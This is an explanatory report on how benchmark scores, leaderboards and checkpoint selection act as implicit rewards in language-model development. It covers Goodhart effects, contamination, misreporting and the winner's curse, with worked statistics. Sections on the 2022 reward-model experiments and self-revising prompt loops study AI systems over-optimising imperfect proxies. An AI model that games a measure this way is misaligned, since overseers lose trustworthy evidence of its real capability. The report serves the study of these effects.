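# Benchmark Hill-Climbing and Leaderboard Optimisation as Implicit Reward Signals in AI Model Development

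## How scores enter the making of a model

In benchmark hill-climbing, a developer changes an AI model or its training, scores the result on a benchmark, keeps the change if the score rises, and then tries another. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by the votes of users who compare models' answers. Leaderboard optimisation is hill-climbing to raise a model's place in such a ranking.

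Neither practice has to involve the training procedure. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce an error or raise a reward. Benchmark scores are usually not part of that calculation. But if a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest benchmark score, that score is an implicit reward, because it helped determine which weights reached the public even though no training step used it.

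### Where developers compare scores and keep one option

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its finished Olmo models along with their data, code and intermediate versions, which gives outsiders an unusually full view of how the models are made. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages a model goes through before release. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one that adds long documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in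 reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones.

Developers start comparing scores before the main training run, when they choose the data mixture, including how much web text, code and mathematics to use. Intuition and training error are both unreliable guides to this choice. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built the small model SmolLM3, warns that scientific papers can make a small model worse, although they look like the best text available. A model trained on Wikipedia shows a lower error than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's next word is easier to predict, but it may be no more capable.

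The team trains small trial models, known as ablations, that each differ from a baseline in one respect, and looks at benchmark scores as well as the error. A typical trial for SmolLM3 took about a day and a half on eight H100 chips. If a change helps, the team adds it to the baseline, and the next change has to beat the new baseline. This is hill-climbing in its simplest form. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which used 115,200 hours of chip time, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The playbook advises checking evaluation code especially carefully because evals "will guide every single decision".

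In small trials, a model may do no better than chance on a hard benchmark, and then the scores cannot separate a good mixture from a bad one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore built a separate suite for development decisions. For small models, it replaces right-or-wrong marking with a smoother measure, the number of bits the model needs per byte of the correct answer (the fewer, the more probable the model finds that answer). They also dropped benchmarks too noisy to support a decision. This effort suggests that developers make many decisions by comparing benchmark scores.

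The next selection point is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before a run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. For supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team ran four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Choosing among checkpoints is another selection point. In the 100-billion-token stage, the team trained the 32-billion-parameter model in two parallel runs, merged models, and used evaluations to decide which checkpoint to carry forward.

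Developers then have to choose which checkpoint to release. Two small models from 2026 have unusually candid records of this choice. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that compresses the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers scored the last five checkpoints on a separate test set, and the one from step 2,200 did marginally best on the aggregate metrics. They instead released the one from step 2,000, which was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads and showed no structural anomaly. They admit that a reader who repeats the published comparison will select step 2,200.

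*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil-first model, reports the opposite problem. The model's developers wrote a selection rule in advance, with conditions on translation, tool use, safety and how the model describes its own identity, but no checkpoint met it. They waived one failed identity item, which made step 700 the earliest checkpoint within two points of the best remaining chat score, and the first author later chose what to release. In both projects, scores narrowed the options and a person made the final choice. The two cases show that "keep the highest score" is too simple a description of the last step, even when all the scores are available, though they don't show how a large commercial laboratory decides.

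The last selection point is the table of results published in the launch announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 leading developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Choosing which results to publish doesn't change the model's weights, but it can influence the next model if engineers start working towards the results the company wants to publish next time.

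### The inner loop and the outer loop

Training proper is the inner loop, in which a program computes gradients that indicate how to change each weight to reduce a loss or raise a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the form of training easiest to compare with selection by score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed rule that gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it does not. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the others less likely,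 while limiting how far the model moves at once.

The outer loop is the developer's cycle of trying variants, scoring them and keeping the best. It resembles GRPO, which scores several answers and makes the model more likely to produce the better ones. Both select by score, so if the score rewards something other than ability, such as a lucky guess or a familiar format, they select for that too.

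The two loops differ greatly in scale, though. A GRPO run of 1,000 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers to each, would score 512,000 answers, whereas the Olmo team's learning-rate comparison had four candidates. The GRPO figures are illustrative, but not unusually large. In the inner loop, every scored answer also contributes to a calculated change in the weights, while the outer loop yields only one number per benchmark for a model that took days or weeks to train, with no indication of which weights to change. Selection is therefore still a form of optimisation, but a much weaker one per step.

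A program runs the inner loop under a reward rule that the developer normally fixes beforehand, while people generally run the outer loop. They may overrule the score, as the Paritok developers did, and they remember what worked when they build later models. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe, the full set of training choices, on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. The small models' scores therefore influenced the large model, even though it had never been among the candidates.

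A project can use the same scoring rule for both training and checkpoint selection. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models handle implied meaning, trained with GRPO and saved a checkpoint at every step. It then graded each checkpoint on a new set of questions, using the same judge that had supplied the training reward, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. The judge's preferences therefore shaped the model through both gradient updates and checkpoint selection. The selection questions did not overlap with the benchmarks on which the study reports its results, so those benchmarks could not directly influence the choice of checkpoint.

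### Goodhart's law and three separate problems

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The web page for Cohere Labs' *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes a shorter version to Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For benchmarks, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to be more capable. Once developers work to raise the score, they may find ways to do so that add less capability than the same rise used to indicate. The short version is too strong if taken literally, because a score that developers target can lose only part of its information. How much it loses should be measured case by case.

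A score can mislead in three ways that are often confused but have different causes and remedies. One is contamination, the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen unintentionally, because public web text includes benchmark problems and their solutions. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba, reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate fell to zero, which is hard to explain unless the older problems were in its training data.

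Developers can also select by test scores, keeping what did well. The training data may then contain no test items, in which case a search for copied questions will find nothing. The usual protection is a held-out set, meaning test items that nobody uses to choose or train anything. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks in this way, covering code, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and did not run Olmo 3 on them before release.

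Misreporting leaves the model unchanged, but the published score does not mean what a reader would assume. Reiter (2025), for example, accuses large developers such as OpenAI of tweaking benchmarks and leaderboard rules to improve their systems' scores. His first example is SWE-bench, a test of software repair and one of the benchmarks he respects. This is one researcher's accusation. The boundary of misreporting is also not always sharp, since a table can mislead by omission even when every figure in it is correct.

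These problems differ in how much blame they deserve and in how they can be fixed. Filtering the training data does not prevent selection, and a misleading table can still be published when the test set was held out. Selection is the hardest of these problems to object to, because careful developers do it routinely. Baack and colleagues similarly treat optimisation from knowledge of how a test works as less severe than training on the test itself. That seems right about any single act, but selection happens at every stage of development, even if contamination never occurs.

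### Why developers rely on scores

Developers want to know how well a model serves its users, but finding out is slow and expensive. A benchmark run needs no users and is far faster than asking people, but Hugging Face still found full runs too slow for its ablations. It used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks, accepting some extra noise in return for speed. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, calls rankings by human vote the de facto gold standard for overall comparison but rules them out for use during development because each data point requires somebody to vote. Human-vote rankings of text models have the same limitation.

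Expert judgement is scarcer still. ZDNet Korea, in an article that discloses the use of AI tools in its writing, quotes Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the voting platform LMArena (earlier called Chatbot Arena), as saying that nearly all the experts he asked to evaluate models declined for lack of time. So developers fall back on tests that a machine can mark. Lambert (2026), who worked on Olmo 3, observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. A team under time pressure will therefore tend to work on raising scores.

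Users and investors also judge models by their scores. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, written when GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were new, noted that people use the figures in launch announcements to decide which laboratory is ahead and often which model to use. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by that leaderboard's scores, though this was a commentator's remark and not a measurement.

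In *Gaming the Arena*, Hind (2025) studies how this works on LMArena and argues that a desire to capture attention, inside the AI community and beyond it, drives the spread of such contests. For example, at its developer conference in May 2025, Google (2025) announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro "sweeps the LMArena leaderboard in all categories" and described Elo scores, which are ratings computed from head-to-head results, as "a measure of progress". Hind uses the term "arena gaming" for developers' efforts to win attention through the platform. The study is a technography, a close description of a technology and the practices around it, so it can explain why a company would want the top place but cannot establish that this wish altered any particular model. Still, a company that opens a product launch with its rank clearly has a commercial reason to care about that rank when it decides which version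 to launch.

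## Why picking the best of many candidates is a form of optimisation

Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model, tests them all on the same benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. On average, the released model will score well above a typical version, and it will probably be somewhat better at other tasks too. How much better depends on why the scores differed. The same is true whether the candidates are checkpoints, data mixtures or finished models.

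### What the winner's lead consists of

A candidate's score can be written as G + B + E. G is general capability, which also helps on other tasks. B is skill specific to this benchmark, such as familiarity with its question format, which helps on new questions of the same kind but not on other tasks. E is noise, including luck with the particular questions on the test, and would not recur in a retest on fresh questions.

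Candidates differ in all three parts. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much they differ in each part. Its square root is the standard deviation, or spread. If the parts vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

If the scores also follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where N is the number of candidates. A University of Washington table lists this expected maximum as 1.54 for 10 draws and 1.87 for 20. For 50 draws, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected gap of 4.498 between the highest and lowest values. The distribution is symmetric around 0, so the expected maximum is half of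 that, or about 2.25.

The returns to extra candidates diminish quickly. Going from 10 to 50 raises the expected maximum by less than half. Nobel's lecture notes, *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2023), give an upper limit on the expected maximum of √(2 ln N) times the spread, which holds even if the candidates are not independent. The limit shows how slowly the lead grows, but Gwern points out in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that it is a poor estimate for small N. For 50 candidates, the limit is 2.80 times the spread.

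The developer sees only the total score, so the share of the lead that comes from capability, G, has to be estimated. If the parts are independent and normal, the best estimate of a candidate's G, measured from the average, is its lead in score multiplied by a fraction, the variance of G divided by the variance of the scores. (This fraction is the slope of the regression line of G on the score. The covariance of G with the score is just the variance of G, because B and E are unrelated to G.) The developer chooses by score alone, so the same fraction applies to the winner. The fractions for B and E are found in the same way, so the lead divides among the three parts in proportion to their variances.

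If the scores of 50 candidates have independent variances of 1 from capability, 1 from benchmark-specific skill and 2 from noise, their total variance is 4 and their standard deviation is 2 points. The best of 50 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.5 points above average. About half of this lead is noise. About 2.25 points would remain on a retest with fresh questions of the same kind, and about 1.1 would carry over to other tasks.

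| Candidates | Expected maximum | Winner's lead on the benchmark | Lead on fresh questions of the same kind | Lead on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The developer gained 1.1 points of real capability without computing a gradient. Choosing directly by capability, if anyone could measure it, would have gained 2.25 points. A longer test would help more than extra candidates. If it halved the variance of the noise, the winner's apparent lead would shrink to 3.9 points, while the gain in capability would rise to 1.3. Removing all the noise would raise that gain to 1.6, but half of the remaining 3.2-point lead would still be specific to the benchmark.

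### What the calculation assumes

Real candidates are rarely independent. Checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, and all candidates usually face the same questions. Anything that raises or lowers every score equally cannot affect the choice, so only the spread among the candidates' scores matters. If some checkpoints are near-copies, 50 of them may give no more choice than a dozen separate runs.

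B and G may also be negatively correlated, because a data mixture that prepares a model for one exam can take training time away from everything else. Suppose the spread of B were three times that of G, their correlation were −0.5, and the noise stayed as in the example. The winner would then score about 6.7 points above the average candidate on the benchmark but be about 0.4 points less capable. If the correlation were positive, selection would work better than in the example.

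The developer chooses from the top of the ranking, where it matters most whether the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution. If it does, Goodhart's law is weak, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). But if very large gaps are common enough (technically, if the gap has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), a better score among the highest scorers goes with a worse result on the goal.

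Contamination could produce such an outlier. If one of the 50 candidates had been trained on the test questions, and this added 10 points to its score but nothing to its capability, it would almost always score highest. The expected gain in capability would then fall from 1.1 points to about zero, even if the other 49 candidates fit the normal model perfectly.

### Repeated rounds

Developers usually build new variants on the last winner, much as plant and animal breeders do. Breeders predict the result with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents exceed their generation's average, h² is the share of the variance that offspring inherit, and R is the resulting rise in the next generation's average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same equation for a system that keeps the best of several revisions of itself.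 In the example, S is 4.5. The next generation inherits capability and benchmark-specific skill but not luck, so h² is one half and R is 2.25 points on the benchmark, half of which is capability.

If a developer repeats this for ten rounds of 50 candidates, with fresh questions each round and the same spread of variants around each winner, the tenth winner will score about 24.7 points above the original average. Capability accounts for 11.2 of those points, benchmark-specific skill for another 11.2, and noise for 2.2. Noise falls from half of the lead after one round to 9% after ten, because each round's luck disappears in the next. The tenth winner would therefore keep most of its lead in a retest on fresh questions of the same kind, although almost half of that lead would be useless outside the benchmark.

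Selecting over several rounds also has a much stronger effect than selecting once from a single large batch. With all 500 candidates in one batch, Cook's approximation puts the expected maximum at about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would lead by about 6 points and gain 1.5 in capability, compared with 11.2 over ten rounds. These figures are optimistic, since real projects run out of easy improvements and the spread between candidates shrinks. Developers also often reuse the same questions, so some of the luck can persist from round to round.

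### How strong the pressure is

Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outcomes before and after optimisation. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, with each outcome weighted by its new probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of the best of N independent draws from a single draw is ln N − (N − 1)/N. It can be derived from each candidate's percentile, u, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so its density is 1, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of the ratio of these densities is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/N for the winner, which gives the formula. For 50 candidates, the divergence is 2.9 nats, or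 4.2 bits, about the information in four yes-or-no answers.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which several earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, however many samples the model draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice. Separate training runs almost never end with identical weights, so the formula should be a fair approximation for choosing among models if few of them tie on score.

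Selection uses those few nats efficiently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if rewards are normally distributed, no method with a divergence of K nats can raise the expected reward by more than √(2K) standard deviations. At 2.9 nats the limit is 2.42 standard deviations, and picking the best of 50 achieves 2.25, or 93% of the limit.

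Gradient training can apply far more optimisation pressure than selection. In the illustrative GRPO run above, 512,000 answers each received a reward of 1 or 0, which could supply at most 512,000 bits. Hugging Face's 100 or so ablations supplied about 100 bits, if each ended in a decision to keep or drop one change. Adding candidates can't easily close this gap, because the divergence produced by selection grows only with the logarithm of their number. Reaching 20 nats in one choice would take about 1.3 billion candidates.

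A bit of selection in the outer loop can have much wider effects than a bit of reward in training. The reward for one answer mainly affects how the model handles that question and similar ones, whereas the choice of a data mixture affects everything the model can do, and later releases may inherit it. A developer who makes twenty choices among 50 candidates for each release applies up to 85 bits of selection, and the same again for the next. This is still far less than gradient training applies, but all of it can push in the same direction for years.

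The comparison is only rough, because reinforcement learning researchers usually measure divergence over a model's answers to a prompt, while the 2.9 nats above apply to the choice of which model to release. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advise against using divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection, even when both act on answers. They found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for similar gains, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

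### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only selection. The other two arise when somebody intervenes on the causes of the measure (causal Goodhart) or when another party with different aims exploits the measure (adversarial Goodhart).

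The 50 candidates illustrate regressional Goodhart. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner is predictably worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Gwern notes that unless two measures are perfectly correlated, the chance that the same candidate ranks first on both falls towards 1/N as the number of candidates, N, grows.

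Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. A developer can still correct for it by shrinking each score towards the average, as in the calculation above. If all the candidates took the same test, the correction changes how well the developer should expect the winner to perform, but not which candidate wins.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct, because the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Readings from calmer days don't reveal the error. Similarly, a benchmark may track capability well among ordinary models but poorly among models that developers have spent years fitting to it.

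### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when selection by an imperfect proxy becomes very strong. Their proxies were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. A GPT-3-series model then generated n answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answer that the proxy rated highest and checked its score from the gold model.

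As n grew, the proxy's rating of the chosen answer kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. The gold reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The researchers chose the curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward began to fall only after more selection.

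Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot explain the fall, because under that model the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, even though some of the pressure selects for noise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers won may keep scoring longer ones higher well past the point where length helps.

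The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment could not capture errors in human judgement. Benchmark scores also may not produce the same curve. A developer choosing among 50 checkpoints applies much less optimisation pressure than someone choosing among 60,000 answers, and an answer key doesn't have the blind spots of a small neural network. A fall in true capability seems more likely after many rounds of development against one benchmark than after a single choice.

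More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how much selection a proxy can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, chose among up to 8,192 answers, and varied the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Extra selection therefore helps only up to a limit set by the proxy's information, and raising that limit takes much more data. If benchmarks behave similarly, a small test can support a choice among only a few closely matched candidates.

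A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to limit how far the trained model can diverge from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper, shows that when errors in the reward have heavy tails, some models within such a limit can earn arbitrarily high reward and still be no more useful than the starting model.

### When selection does little harm

Selection by score works well when capability accounts for most of the variance among the candidates. If capability accounted for 3.6 of the total variance of 4 in the example, the winner would still lead by 4.5 points, and about 4 of those points would carry over to other tasks. This is plausible when the candidates differ greatly, for example in size or length of training. It is less plausible for the last few checkpoints of a single run, which may be almost equally capable. Choosing the highest scorer then does the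 user little harm, since any of them would have served about as well, but the published score is too high.

A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these situations applies. If the winner leads by 4.5 points, the developer has to test it on fresh questions and on different tasks to find out whether 4 or 1.1 of those points reflect capability.

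## The winner's curse in choosing a checkpoint

The winner's curse is the upward bias in the measured score of a candidate chosen for scoring highest. When developers compare several checkpoints on the same test, the one with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had its score raised by luck. This happens even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake. Only the noise in a score causes the bias, since capability and benchmark-specific skill persist on a retest.

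Statisticians knew about the problem long before language models. In 2006, Smith and Winkler described it in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse, meaning that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In machine learning, Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that choosing among models on a finite sample can overfit that sample, so that performance measured on the same sample is overestimated.

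### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have written. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, and the test has n independent questions, the typical distance between its measured score and p is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 9 percentage points for a model that gets half of 30 questions right, and 3.5 points for one that gets 60% of 200 right. Many well-known tests are about this small. *GPQA Diamond*, a set of hard science questions, has 198, so one question is worth about half a point, as *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) notes.

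Random decoding is another source of noise. A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same weights can get a question right once and wrong the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated tests of small open models in which only the seed, the number that initialises the random number generator, changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds.

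The standard error formula gives 8.3 points for that accuracy and test length. With one answer per question, this figure includes chance variation from both the choice of questions and decoding, so decoding accounts for about a third of the variance here. Averaging over ten seeds, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks, would cut the decoding part from 4.8 points to 1.5. The total would fall only from 8.3 to 6.9, because the model would still face the same 30 problems.

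Even with averaging, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), repeated evaluations of a fixed checkpoint had standard deviations between 0.5 and 5.6 points, even though each evaluation averaged eight attempts.

Training also involves chance. A training seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that changed only this seed and tested the resulting models on 1,000 questions with no randomness in decoding. The questions alone implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. The researchers concluded that they "had been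 reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

Other projects had steadier training. *On-Policy Self-Training* reports a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points over three seeds. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of AI agents that improve other language models, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. These figures are all rough estimates because they come from only three seeds.

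Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next within a run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) observed a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer who can't afford to repeat a large run can therefore use its saved checkpoints to roughly estimate how much scores would vary between repeats.

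What counts as noise depends on what the developer is choosing, so seed variation is a bigger problem when comparing training recipes than when choosing among finished checkpoints. A lucky seed may produce weights that really are better, and a developer who releases those weights keeps the benefit. The benefit doesn't carry over if the developer credits the recipe and reuses it to train a larger model.

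### How far the winner's score is too high

Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 60%, and a developer tests them all on the same 200 questions and reports the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 3.46 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 6.5 points, above the true accuracy. The developer will then report about 66.5% for a model that is no better than the other 19.

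Independence is unrealistic because checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right. If their errors correlate at 0.75, they share three quarters of the error variance. This shared error doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest, and it averages out to zero over many tests. Only the remaining quarter of the variance, with a standard deviation of 1.73 points, can make one checkpoint look better than another. The winner's score is then 3.2 points too high on average.

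This correlation is easier to understand as a rate of disagreement. Two models with 60% accuracy and uncorrelated answers would split on 48% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. At a correlation of 0.75, they would split on 12%, or 24 of the 200, and the other 176 questions would not contribute to the difference between their scores. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) use the same fact to save money in *Scoring What Matters*. When two checkpoints give identical answers, the answer's score cancels out of the difference, so they can avoid paying for a judgement. Their method avoided 55.8% of the judgements for updates of one small model and 90.1% for another, after they had removed duplicates.

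The table applies this calculation to tests of other lengths, again for the best of 20 equally good checkpoints with 60% accuracy.

| Questions | Standard error | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

### Biased scores and bad choices

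In this example all 20 checkpoints were equally good, so the developer could not have picked a bad one, and only the published score was wrong. Now suppose that their true accuracies differ, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the noise that separates their scores still has a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the winner's score is 3.7 points above the average. True differences in accuracy account for only a quarter of the variance in scores, so the winner is really 0.9 points better than average, and its score is 2.8 points too high. The best of the 20 would have been 1.9 points better than average. Choosing on a noisy test therefore leaves the developer about 1 point short of the best checkpoint, but still 0.9 points ahead of a random pick.

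If the scores are equally noisy and there is no prior reason to favour any candidate, the top-scoring checkpoint is still the best choice, because shrinking all the scores towards the average doesn't change their order. In that case, the winner's curse is a reason to distrust the winner's score, but not to choose the runner-up.

This stops being true when some candidates' scores are noisier than others'. Suppose true accuracies centre on 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. One checkpoint scores 66% on 50 questions and another scores 64% on 1,000. Because 50 questions give only a rough measure of accuracy, the best estimate of the first checkpoint's true accuracy is 60.5%, while the estimate for the second is 62.5%, which makes the second the better choice despite its lower score. A lower scorer can also be the better choice when a developer gives promising candidates extra runs and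 keeps each one's best result.

A developer can also use prior knowledge to overrule the score. *PragReST* breaks exact ties between checkpoints by choosing the later one, on the grounds that it has absorbed more of the training signal. A developer should have a much stronger prior when most proposed changes do harm, and Hu and Tang derive a threshold for this case. If proposals change the true score by μ on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the measured gain has noise e, a change is worth keeping only if the measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². With an average loss of 1 point, a spread of 1 point and noise of 2 points, the threshold is 4 points. Keeping every change that raises the measured score is the right rule only if proposals are neutral on average.

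### Hu and Tang's experiments with prompts

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems that revise themselves. In their main experiments, a Qwen model of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the loop gives the model four of its own mistakes, and the model writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang varied the selection set from 16 to 256 items and used 600 held-out items to check how good each result really was. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

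Hu and Tang's formula for the expected overstatement of the best candidate's gain is (1 − h²)σκ plus the average error that all candidates share, which is zero on a fresh selection set. They credit it to Smith and Winkler, among others. κ is the expected maximum, in standard deviations, for the number of candidates, σ is the standard deviation of their measured gains, and h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that reflects real differences. For the 20 checkpoints with a true spread of 1 point, h² is a quarter, σ is 2 and κ is 1.87, which gives the 2.8 points above.

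Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard error. Its measured gain is correct on average, but when the loop accepts the change, the measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high.

The formula predicted the average overstatement well but was inaccurate for some individual settings. For changes accepted in the first round, with 16 selection items, the mean overstatement was 9.1 points and the prediction was 9.0. In one of the four settings, the overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9, and in another it was 12.9 against 7.0. For later changes, the overstatement was smaller than the formula implies. Hu and Tang suggest that this is because luck had also raised the current instruction's score, making it harder for new ones to beat, though they didn't isolate that cause.

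The main study's design and hypotheses were written down before the first run, and it used eight seeds in each of four combinations of model and task. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out data. Gaps of this size are unsurprising, because the standard error for 16 items at 50% accuracy is 12.5 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger selection set reduced the gap by about 15 points in three settings and by a less certain 10.5 points on Banking77.

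The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected a larger selection set to produce better instructions. On TREC, it raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on GSM8K they found no clear benefit. In an earlier exploratory run on Banking77, held-out accuracy had fallen while the selection score rose. This loss did not recur. Held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting point, which is within the standard error of 0.7, although the loops' reported gains were 12.5 points.

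Two cautious acceptance rules also failed to help. One estimated each change's true effect using data from a pilot, and the other chose a candidate on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs with 16 items, they ended 2.1 and 1.6 points behind keeping whatever scored higher, with standard errors of about 1 point, so neither difference was statistically clear. In these loops, correcting the reported score was much easier than improving the choice.

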